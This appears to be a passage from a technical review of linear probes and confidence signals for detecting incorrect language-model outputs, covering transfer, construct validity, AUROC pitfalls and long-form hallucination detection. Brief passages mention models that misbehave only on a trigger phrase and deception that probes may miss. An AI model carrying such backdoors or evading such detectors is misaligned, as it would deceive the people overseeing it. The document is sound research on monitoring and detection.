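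cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

If a hidden state had only two numbers, uncorrelated and with variances of 1 and 0.0001, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) would have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they would look like opposites. But they would rank examples almost identically, because the second number barely varies between examples. Their weighted similarity would be +0.98.

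The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets, while ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, because two probes with a low ordinary cosine can still agree on nearly every answer. It does not affect the drops in AUROC they measured.

The 98% is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. If a probe fitted on the target ranks its answers almost perfectly, as these did, then another probe whose scores correlate with it will also rank them well. The measure also can't be used to predict transfer to a task without labels. Σ can be estimated from unlabelled examples, but w_B is a probe fitted on the target, which requires labels.

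### A favourable case

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports the most encouraging results for probes trained without labels from the target task. The researchers fitted probes on simple statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and chemical symbols. They then applied them to statements joined by "and" or "or", to MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), to TriviaQA, and to questions whose answers depend on a passage in the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes generally worked on all of these, and on MMLU they usually did better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. Giving the model some wrong worked examples hardly affected the scores for its final answer.

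In the tests on negation and compound statements, however, "success" means only an AUROC above 0.5. By that standard, probes fitted on plain statements transferred to negated ones on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The choice of layer may instead explain the failures, at least in the 8B model. The researchers probed that model at about layer 12, roughly where *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found the flipping direction to be as strong as the stable one.

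A filtering experiment gives a better idea of the probe's practical value. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those the probe scored above 0.5. This kept 80.26% of the answers and raised the share that were correct from 55.29% to 64.06%. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The filter helps but is far from a reliable check, even though the probe was transferred only from simple facts to trivia.

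### Training with the target task, or without it

Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all their datasets, including both kinds of lie. It performed about as well on each dataset as the best probe fitted on a single dataset. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

Azizian and colleagues found a similar result, although their title suggests otherwise. When they trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did almost as well as the seven separate probes. Both papers found that one direction can work for many tasks if it is fitted to examples from all of them.

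The negation experiment shows how this is consistent with poor transfer. Among plain statements about cities, the true ones are exactly those that match a city with its country. A probe could therefore classify them perfectly using a direction for either truth or matching, and the training data doesn't favour one over the other. Adding negated statements rules out the matching direction. A broad training set likewise eliminates directions that work on some tasks and fail on others, but only if they fail on a task in the set.

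Joint training of this kind needs labels from the target dataset, so it cannot be used for outputs without an answer key. In the relevant test, Azizian and colleagues left the target dataset out of training, and performance fell on all seven datasets.

A probe can still work on a task left out of its training. Without any training on GSM8K, Kadavath and colleagues' model had an AUROC on it of 0.62 after training on trivia alone and 0.75 after training on trivia and three other tasks. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and found that probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets jointly raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

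Liu and colleagues tested most directly how much accuracy drops when a probe isn't trained on the kinds of task it is tested on. Their eight test datasets covered three kinds of task. A logistic-regression probe averaged 69% accuracy when training excluded all three kinds, and 79% when training included examples from each test dataset. The gain varied widely, from about 3 points for TriviaQA to 26 for a news-summary dataset, where the probe may have picked up some quirk of the supplied wrong summaries. A simpler difference-of-averages probe gained only about one point from the added examples, with rounded scores of 70% without them and 72% with them.

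The probe's advantage over other methods varied by model. With LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the best probe trained without the target tasks averaged 73.9%, while asking the model whether the answer was correct gave 72.7%. With Mistral-7B, the probe beat the best alternative by nearly 13 points. Fine-tuning all of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, instead of fitting a probe to it, reached 78% on the excluded tasks. The probe's linear form is therefore part of what limits it, though the 16 small networks that Azizian and colleagues tried show that a more complex probe doesn't automatically help.

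The type of label probably explains some of the remaining differences. Ying and colleagues got their best transfer on short statements they had written into the chat, and Liu and colleagues also mostly used supplied answers. Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues tested whether the model's own answer was correct and found narrower transfer. Someone monitoring a model's recommendations also needs to know whether the model's own output is correct. Both groups that tested this used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several of these papers found better transfer in larger models. Their results may therefore understate transfer in current systems, which are far larger.

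These experiments suggest that a probe trained on many fixed-answer tasks will do better than chance on a new task but worse than a probe trained on that task. They don't show how much worse it will do in any particular case. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

### Moral questions with agreed answers

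Probes fitted on facts worked well on the ethical statements used by Ying and colleagues, but this may not settle the matter for value-laden outputs. The statements come from the commonsense part of ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. They kept only descriptions of fewer than 100 characters, such as "I told the jury the correct information". The model replies either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and the label depends on whether people generally regard the behaviour as ethical.

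Nearly everyone agrees that people should tell a jury the truth, so this item has one accepted answer, like a question about the capital of France, even though its subject is moral. The result shows that the probe transfers across subject matter, but not whether it transfers to questions on which informed people disagree.

The agreement also makes it impossible to tell what the probe responds to. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* cautions that truth probes probably capture a mixture of objective fact and widely accepted belief, because language models learn by imitating human writing. On the jury item, a probe that tracked popular opinion would score as well as one that tracked whether the act was right. Opinion is divided on the ventilator item, so a probe that tracked popular opinion would have no settled opinion to track.

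## What does a correctness probe actually pick up?

Researchers can't use the jury statement to separate truth from popular opinion, but on factual questions they have labels that help them separate correctness from the properties that usually accompany it. Those who tried to do so found that a good part of many published scores comes from something other than correctness, such as task type or answer length.

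### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, since it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, a pattern that fits anxiety much better than ambition.

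A probe's AUROC on trivia describes how well it predicts which answers will be marked correct on one kind of test. Calling the probe a measure of confidence, or using it on a moral verdict, assumes that it measures an underlying quality, or construct. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that construct validity matters whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality of interest, as is the case for judgment-laden outputs.

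Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computational systems. One of their examples is software meant to select the US patients with the greatest needs for extra care, but which predicted patients' future costs instead. Black patients had generated much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, so a model can predict costs accurately and still measure need poorly. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

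Their framework has many parts, and three tests drawn from it suit probes well:

- **Agreement:** the score should correlate with other measures of the same thing.
- **Independence:** it should not follow things it has no reason to follow, such as answer length.
- **Robustness:** it should survive changes to surface features, such as wording or the presence of "not".

Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures nobody has validated can give false reassurance. Passing these tests is also a matter of degree.

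### Testing three signals on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, compares verbalized confidence, agreement among sampled answers, and a probe. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and pass rules before seeing the results. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including a base and a chat version of the largest. The questions came in six tiers: popular and obscure facts from the PopQA dataset, the harder SimpleQA, grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and easy and hard problems from MATH. Each combination of model and tier, which they call a cell, had 500 questions.

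Their probes predict self-consistency, not correctness. For each question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled the question "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for its cell. A question that the model always answers with the same wrong name therefore counts as consistent. The probe predicts the label from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

One hypothesis was that probes start to work at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning. It passed the pre-registered test at five depths, but a stricter check gave a borderline p-value of 0.052. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up, which was not pre-registered, at 21 depths. They defined onset as the first of two consecutive depths with an AUROC of at least 0.65. On average, onset came 7% of the way through the layers for recall and 28% for reasoning.

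The onset-layer probe gives no evidence that the model has already computed anything about its own memory at that depth, such as whether it can recall a fact. In 9 of the 11 recall cells, the probe failed to beat a surface baseline, a predictor trained only on the text of the question. The baseline was TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to distinctive ones. For the 7B chat model on obscure PopQA questions, the probe scored 0.70 and the baseline scored 0.79.

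The best layer beat word counts in all 11 recall cells, but this means little because the study kept only cells in which some layer did so. The margins are more informative. On popular facts, the best layer of the 7B base model reached 0.93, against 0.79 for word counts. On GSM8K, word counts scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and the probe beat them at onset in all four cells that qualified. The hidden states therefore carry some information beyond the wording, at least in deeper layers and on word problems.

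Different measures of verbalized confidence did not agree even with one another. The researchers asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. They had required correlations of at least 0.60, but the number and the label correlated at 0.13, the number and the choice at −0.07, and the label and the choice at 0.25. Under the scoring used for the choice, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

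Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, found a similar mismatch in larger models. He used AUROC to measure how well verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers in 33 models on MMLU. Twenty of them had also taken a different test, in which they kept or withdrew each answer. Among those 20, a model's AUROC on MMLU did not predict its AUROC on the other test (rank correlation 0.00). The tests differed in both questions and format, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of format.

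### How a poor signal can look well calibrated

As mentioned earlier, the three signals in the Qwen2.5 study had similar calibration errors but differed widely in resolution. Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows how that can happen:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence group is from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, so it is the same for every signal on the same questions. The comparison uses 842 questions that have all three signals.

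| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalized confidence has the best calibration error but the worst Brier score. The models got 28% of these questions right, and their rescaled verbalized confidence stayed close to that figure. In nine of the ten cells, it never rose above 0.50.

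### Difficulty and familiarity

A probe could predict errors just by recognizing hard questions. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, using about 4,000 competition mathematics problems whose difficulty for secondary-school students was known. They trained probes on the model's hidden states before it began answering, some to predict the difficulty for students and others to predict how often the model itself would succeed.

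The probes predicted student difficulty more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. TF-IDF reached 0.72 to 0.74 on student difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 on the model's success rate. Much of what makes a problem hard for people is therefore visible in its wording, and it is easier to read from the hidden states than whether the model will succeed.

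Human difficulty explains only part of what the probes pick up. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the student data did at every effort setting. These probes passed part of the independence test because they tracked something specific to the model.

Linear probes read before the model starts answering became worse at predicting correctness as the model reasoned for longer. Across three mathematics datasets, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the model's accuracy from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. A signal read before the model starts also can't reflect mistakes it makes while reasoning, and longer reasoning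 creates more opportunities for mistakes.

For recall, the corresponding alternative explanation is that the probe detects how popular the topic is. The Qwen2.5 study separated popular from obscure PopQA questions but did not test whether popularity explains the probe's scores within each group. Because familiarity and accuracy diverged clearly in the Polish models described earlier, a good score on recall questions alone can't rule out that the probe is detecting familiarity.

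### Ranking questions and ranking attempts

Suppose a model tries an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then tries a hard one ten times and gets one right. A signal gives every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard question 0.1. There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one:

- In 81 pairs, a right answer to the easy question outscores a wrong answer to the hard one.
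- In 1 pair, a wrong answer to the easy question outscores a right answer to the hard one.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question, so they tie, and each tie counts as half.

Suppose a model attempts two questions equally often, getting one right 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and a confidence signal gives every attempt its question's success rate as a score. If we pair right attempts with wrong ones across both questions, the right attempt scores higher in 81 of every 100 pairs and ties in 18. Ties count half, so AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The signal is also perfectly calibrated, because its scores are the true success rates. But it can't be used to separate right attempts from wrong ones on the same question, because they all get the same score.

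Any probe that uses only the hidden state at the end of the prompt gives every attempt at a question the same score, because that state is the same for every attempt. Its AUROC within a question is therefore exactly 0.5. It can help decide which questions to send to a person, but it can't help choose between two answers to the ventilator question or show that a particular verdict is bad.

Pooling can also create apparent agreement between signals. In the Qwen2.5 study, raw verbalized confidence and the probe's score correlated at only 0.09. When the researchers rescaled each signal within each cell and pooled the cells again, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells.

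In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how well probes distinguish passing from failing attempts at the same programming problem. They studied diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly masked draft, and used only problems on which a model had both passing and failing attempts. The probes read hidden states from the attempt itself. Their peak within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores.

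The probes also held up in a robustness test. The researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", so that passing and failing versions looked almost identical. The probe for one model, DiffuCoder-7B, still ranked them with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two sets of more than 300 programs each, which style alone can't explain.

However, reading hidden states added little to token probabilities. On 95 attempts at 19 problems, the DiffuCoder probe scored 0.842 and a simple entropy measure scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability the model gave the program scored 0.703. The samples are too small for either difference to mean much.

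Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar split between detecting a problem and predicting its outcome. They gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one. A probe trained to distinguish corrupted from clean contexts reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings. Among the corrupted contexts, the same probe was near chance at predicting which ones would lead to a wrong final answer. Another probe might do better, since this one was trained to detect corruption. The difference between detecting a mistake in the context and predicting failure also matters for agents.

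Even a real rise in AUROC can come from better accuracy rather than better self-assessment. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with high confidence. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77, mainly because the newer model got 83% of those questions right. Its confidence on the remaining errors barely changed. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80 and confidence on the remaining errors fell by about eight points, so only the Claude comparison suggests better self-assessment.

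### A detector for the type of task

The arithmetic of pooled questions also applies to pooled tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) re-examined detectors evaluated on RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers based on supplied documents or data, in which people have marked the answers that contain unsupported content. The dataset mixes question answering, summarization, and writing text from JSON data (data-to-text). LLaMA-2 7B made unsupported claims in 86% of the data-to-text outputs, 52% of the question-answering outputs, and 46% of the summaries.

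The researchers wrote a rule that ignores the answer and predicts an error if the task is data-to-text and no error otherwise. Its AUROC was 0.71. Two published detectors that use probes scored 0.70 and 0.71. ReDeEP, a more elaborate method that also uses the model's internals, scored 0.73 and 0.75 in its two versions.

The breakdown by task is worse for ReDeEP. Its token-level version scored 0.73 on the whole dataset but 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. The overall score is higher than all three because many of the pairs used to calculate it compare outputs from different tasks. A linear probe could also identify the data-to-text (JSON) task perfectly from hidden states, so a detector trained on the mixture could use the task as a shortcut.

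Hidden states may still contain other information. Dubanowska and colleagues fitted their own linear probes, which scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within individual tasks, a more realistic estimate than the 0.80 they reached on the whole dataset. The probe fitted to RAGTruth fell to 0.51 on a different dataset, SQuAD.

### Long answers that count as wrong

Length can mislead an evaluation even when every question comes from the same task. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) examines how researchers decide whether an answer is correct. Many use an automatic score such as ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer.

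Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "It is the city of Paris". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the F1 score is 2/7, or about 0.29. With the common cut-off of 0.5, this correct answer is marked wrong. Its token probability will also tend to be low, because longer answers usually have lower probability. The evaluation then counts that low probability as a correctly detected error, even though the answer was right.

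Santilli and colleagues proved that AUROC is systematically wrong when the grader's mistakes share a cause with the confidence signal. They demonstrated this with length, but any shared cause has the same effect. They also proved that mistakes unrelated to the signal only add noise, which at worst pulls AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method.

One study tested eight confidence signals with seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets. Changing only the grader changed which signals ranked highest, and probes were among the signals whose rank changed most. Predictors that used only answer length did well under the word-overlap graders but came last when another language model judged the answers. Model judges also agreed with people better than the other graders did on a sample of 450 answers.

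Model judges are the usual choice for open-ended outputs too, but this study covered only questions with short answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge and a signal may share other biases, such as a preference for certain words or styles. They also warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source of the signal, since its mistakes could then affect both the signal and the judge's verdicts. Judgment-laden outputs have no answer key, so a preference for confident-sounding prose would be hard to notice.

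### Negation and other companions of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether input-truth probes still work when "not" is added to a statement. They rebuilt an earlier method on LLaMA 30B, training small neural networks on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes classified 81% to 83% of new scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to between 53% and 60%.

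Newer probes on the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B did better, handling negated statements about cities well (see the previous section). Levinstein and Herrmann also used late layers, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The newer model or the simpler statements may have helped.

Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument still holds after this improvement. They list properties that coincide with truth in ordinary training data, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". To rule one out as what the probe detects, researchers need correctly labeled statements where it differs from truth. Such statements are available for negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that nobody can label "We are morally responsible for our choices" without controversy, so researchers have to leave statements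 like it out, even though those statements would show how the probe behaves on contested questions.

Smith and Chughtai (2025) raise a related problem for deception detectors. Some experimental models behave badly only when a trigger phrase appears. It is unclear whether to label this behaviour strategic deception or a conditioned reflex, and a detector trained on it reproduces whichever label the researchers choose.

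Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The method rewards the probe for giving the two probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. In the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, regardless of which was true. It had learned to detect the word "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

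The requirement that probabilities add up is too weak to pick out truth. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as a probe for "true". This is a serious limitation for judgment-laden outputs, where a method that needs no labels would be most useful.

Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether a probe's output is the model's own confidence. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can forecast well by reversing his predictions, but your forecasts are not his beliefs. They argue that a pattern in the hidden states counts as the model's belief only if the model uses it.

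Miglani and colleagues added the probe's direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states while it wrote programs. The model solved 43% of the tasks without any change, and the same share on average when they added ten random directions instead. Pushing towards "failing" cut this to 30%, but pushing towards "passing" also reduced it, to 39%. The direction has some connection to the model's performance, but adding it doesn't work as a way to control correctness. The researchers suggest that an overall verdict of "wrong" may be too coarse for identifying which part of a program needs changing.

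### Consistency mistaken for correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of clustering, which measures only how consistent the model's outputs are with each other. If so, most of these methods, like semantic entropy, cannot detect errors the model makes consistently.

To support this, they used each of three methods to list the 10% of science questions on which Qwen2.5-32B was most uncertain, then measured how much the lists overlapped. Their figures imply that any two lists shared 15% to 37% of their questions, compared with 10% for random lists. Methods that measured the same uncertainty well should produce lists that overlap far more.

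One objection is that these methods are supposed to measure what the model believes, so a model with a firm false belief should get a high confidence score. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between belief and correctness in theory. They reply that a safeguard is useful only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones, and that researchers already evaluate these methods by that standard when they report AUROC.

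Another objection is that consistency predicts correctness well on standard benchmarks. Chen and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate the averages, while confident errors pass undetected. Their response is a fair criticism of consistency as a safeguard, but it doesn't establish their stronger claim that the field has made a "category error", because consistency can help predict correctness even if it misses some errors.

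They exempt probes trained on correctness labels, which depend partly on facts outside the model. The exemption doesn't apply to the Qwen2.5 probes, which learned to predict semantic entropy and so also miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Even a probe trained on correctness may track consistency instead, because a model's consistent answers are usually correct. Lu's experiments with wrong answers that the model endorsed suggest that something like this can happen.

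### When a proxy is good enough

It may not matter what a probe measures, as long as it predicts something useful. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can arrange blocks but finds that a block test predicts something he does care about. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each MATH problem to one of several models, a task for which detecting difficulty is enough, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

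Cronbach and Meehl add that this reasoning covers only the criterion someone has already tested. Predictions about new situations depend on knowing what the test measures. For a probe that tracks a proxy, transfer requires the following:

- **The proxy still has to vary.** Dubanowska and colleagues' rule scores 0.71 on a mixture of tasks, but on a dataset with no data-to-text outputs it would give every answer the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.
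- **The proxy has to relate to correctness as it did before.** Medical costs stopped being a fair guide to need when patients differed in their access to care. Consistency stops being a good guide to correctness when a model has learned a common misconception.
- **The decision has to need only what the proxy supplies.** Difficulty can help choose which model gets a question, but not which of two answers to accept.

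If the new task has an answer key, a modest labelled sample is enough to check all of this. Without an answer key, researchers can still see whether the scores vary and work out whether the decision is between questions or between answers, but they cannot check whether higher scores still go with better outputs.

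## Do the signals survive in long, open-ended factual writing?

A one-page biography has no single correct version, but most of its sentences contain facts that someone can look up. Researchers therefore score long text piece by piece, which gives them accuracy labels for writing that is much closer to everyday model output than trivia answers are.

### How to score a page

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each text into atomic claims, each with one checkable piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" makes three claims, about her birthplace, birth year and prizes. Another language model labelled each claim 1 if every detail was right and 0 if any part was wrong, vague or unsupported. A probe gave each claim a score, and AUROC here measures how well those scores separate claims labelled 1 from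 those labelled 0.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use smaller pieces, because a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence and they wanted to catch errors as the model writes. They label entities, such as names, dates and citations. Their probe gives every token a probability *p* of belonging to a made-up entity, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens:

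score(entity) = max pᵢ, over the tokens i in the entity

In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The maximum score across the tokens picks up that one bad token, while an average would dilute it.

Atomic claims have right answers in principle, but these scores measure agreement with another model's labels, which contain errors. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet check entities with web search, and a person agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When they planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeller found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Srey and colleagues found that one candidate labeller, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked every claim in a sample about books as true, so they used GPT-5.4 Mini for the long texts. It had reference documents for only one of their nine domains.

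### From short answers to long text

Srey and colleagues compared 19 features, or ways of summarizing what happens inside a model as it answers. Some are raw hidden states, such as the last token's state at the final layer. Others describe attention, such as the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the text already written. Structured features compress the internals much further. "Internal variance", for instance, consists of only three numbers: the entropy of the token probabilities and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers. One of those two is

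V = 1 − ‖ (1 / (L + 1)) Σ h̄ₗ / ‖h̄ₗ‖ ‖

where h̄ₗ is the answer's average hidden state at layer l and the sum runs over layers 0 to L. V is 0 if the states at all layers point the same way and 1 if they cancel out.

They fitted linear probes on seven short-answer benchmarks covering factual questions, yes/no questions and multiple choice. The table gives AUROC for four of the features. The first column shows the average over five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two are for Qwen3-8B alone.

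| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The raw features perform better on familiar data but lose most of their advantage when the format changes. Srey and colleagues suggest that these features carry task-specific information, which a probe can learn by mistake. A probe with three inputs is much less able to learn it.

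They then pooled about 7,000 labelled answers from all seven benchmarks, fitted new probes, and applied them to long text without using any labels from it. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 entities, from prompts such as "Tell me about the landmark [name]." Each model produced between 542 and 983 claims per domain. The table compares the last-token hidden state ("hidden") with internal variance ("variance").

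| Domain | Qwen3-8B: hidden | Qwen3-8B: variance | Gemma 3 12B: hidden | Gemma 3 12B: variance | Llama 3.1 8B: hidden | Llama 3.1 8B: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, first set | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Biographies, second set | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Artworks | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Books | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
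| Cities | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Events | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Inventions | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Landmarks | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Movies | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Average without the first set | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

In Qwen and Llama, internal variance beat the raw hidden state in every domain. In Gemma the two averaged the same, and several combinations in the table are close to chance. Gemma's lookback ratio was worse, averaging 0.49 and falling to 0.44 on events. Some of the variation is noise. About 95% of Gemma's claims about books were true, leaving only roughly 29 false ones, so the standard errors there are about 0.05.

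Internal variance, the better feature, may owe its success to entropy, one of the three numbers it contains. Used alone and without training, entropy averaged 0.68 for Qwen, 0.61 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama, matching or slightly beating internal variance on all three. Some other pretrained probes did a little better, but for each model the best of them was within about 0.01 of the best untrained method. Srey and colleagues recommend pretrained probes as a low-compute starting point when nobody has labelled the target domain, since they need one generated text where semantic entropy needed five samples, but plain entropy also needs only one.

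Training a probe on labels from long text raised its score substantially, but mostly in the domain the labels came from. A probe fitted to Qwen's hidden states on 256 claims from the first set of biographies scored 0.78 on that set, compared with 0.55 for the probe trained on short answers. The probe trained on biographies averaged 0.62 on the other eight domains.

### Training on long text

Srey and colleagues credit Han, Band and colleagues (2025) with showing that linear probes can detect factual errors in long text, including text about other entities and by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on thousands of long answers about topics, famous people, research citations and court cases, plus some trivia. They prompted the models to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so these answers are denser in checkable detail than ordinary writing.

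For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, while entropy and semantic entropy reached 0.71. On medical questions from HealthBench, which were not in the training data, the probe again scored 0.87 and no uncertainty measure exceeded 0.65. The probe's advantage was smaller on trivia, where entropy beat it for Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.94 to 0.92. Uncertainty measures probably do worse on long text because many words have good alternatives, as in the ordinary passages that Haviv and colleagues used.

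Obeso and colleagues also trained linear probes for the 8B model on trivia alone. On long text, these probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text, regardless of how many trivia examples they were trained on. They did about as well as perplexity, an untrained measure based on token probabilities, which scored 0.76. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. Together with the results of Srey and colleagues, this suggests that hidden states are useful for long text mainly when labelled long text is available for training.

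Even the best version of the detector, which also trains small adapters inside the model and raised the 70B score to 0.90, misses many made-up entities. It catches 72% of them if it may wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. When the researchers used probe scores to make models stop and decline to answer, reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

The same probes also detected wrong answers to MATH problems, although their training labels covered only entities. The linear probe reached 0.86 for the 70B model and 0.85 for the 8B model, compared with 0.79 and 0.85 for semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign of a broader correctness signal. But length might explain part of this result, because they scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions have more chances to score high, and harder problems tend to need longer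 solutions.

### Reading another model's text

A detector does not need access to the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues ran each model's answers through four other models and scored them with probes fitted to those four. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the answers were scored using the model that wrote them. Srey and colleagues scored claims written by Qwen3-8B using the internals of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Internal variance averaged 0.69, against 0.68 with Qwen3-8B's own internals.

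These results make it doubtful that the probes mainly measure a model's internal uncertainty about what it writes. Obeso and colleagues found that larger models made better detectors, and that every detector did better on text by smaller models. We would expect this if the detectors use a model's knowledge to recognize statements that look wrong. The probes may therefore be closer to the input-truth probes described earlier than to output-correctness probes, even though they were trained on models' own outputs. This doesn't make them less useful for catching invented dates, but it weakens the case for calling their score the confidence of the model that wrote the text.

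### True and false answers to the same question

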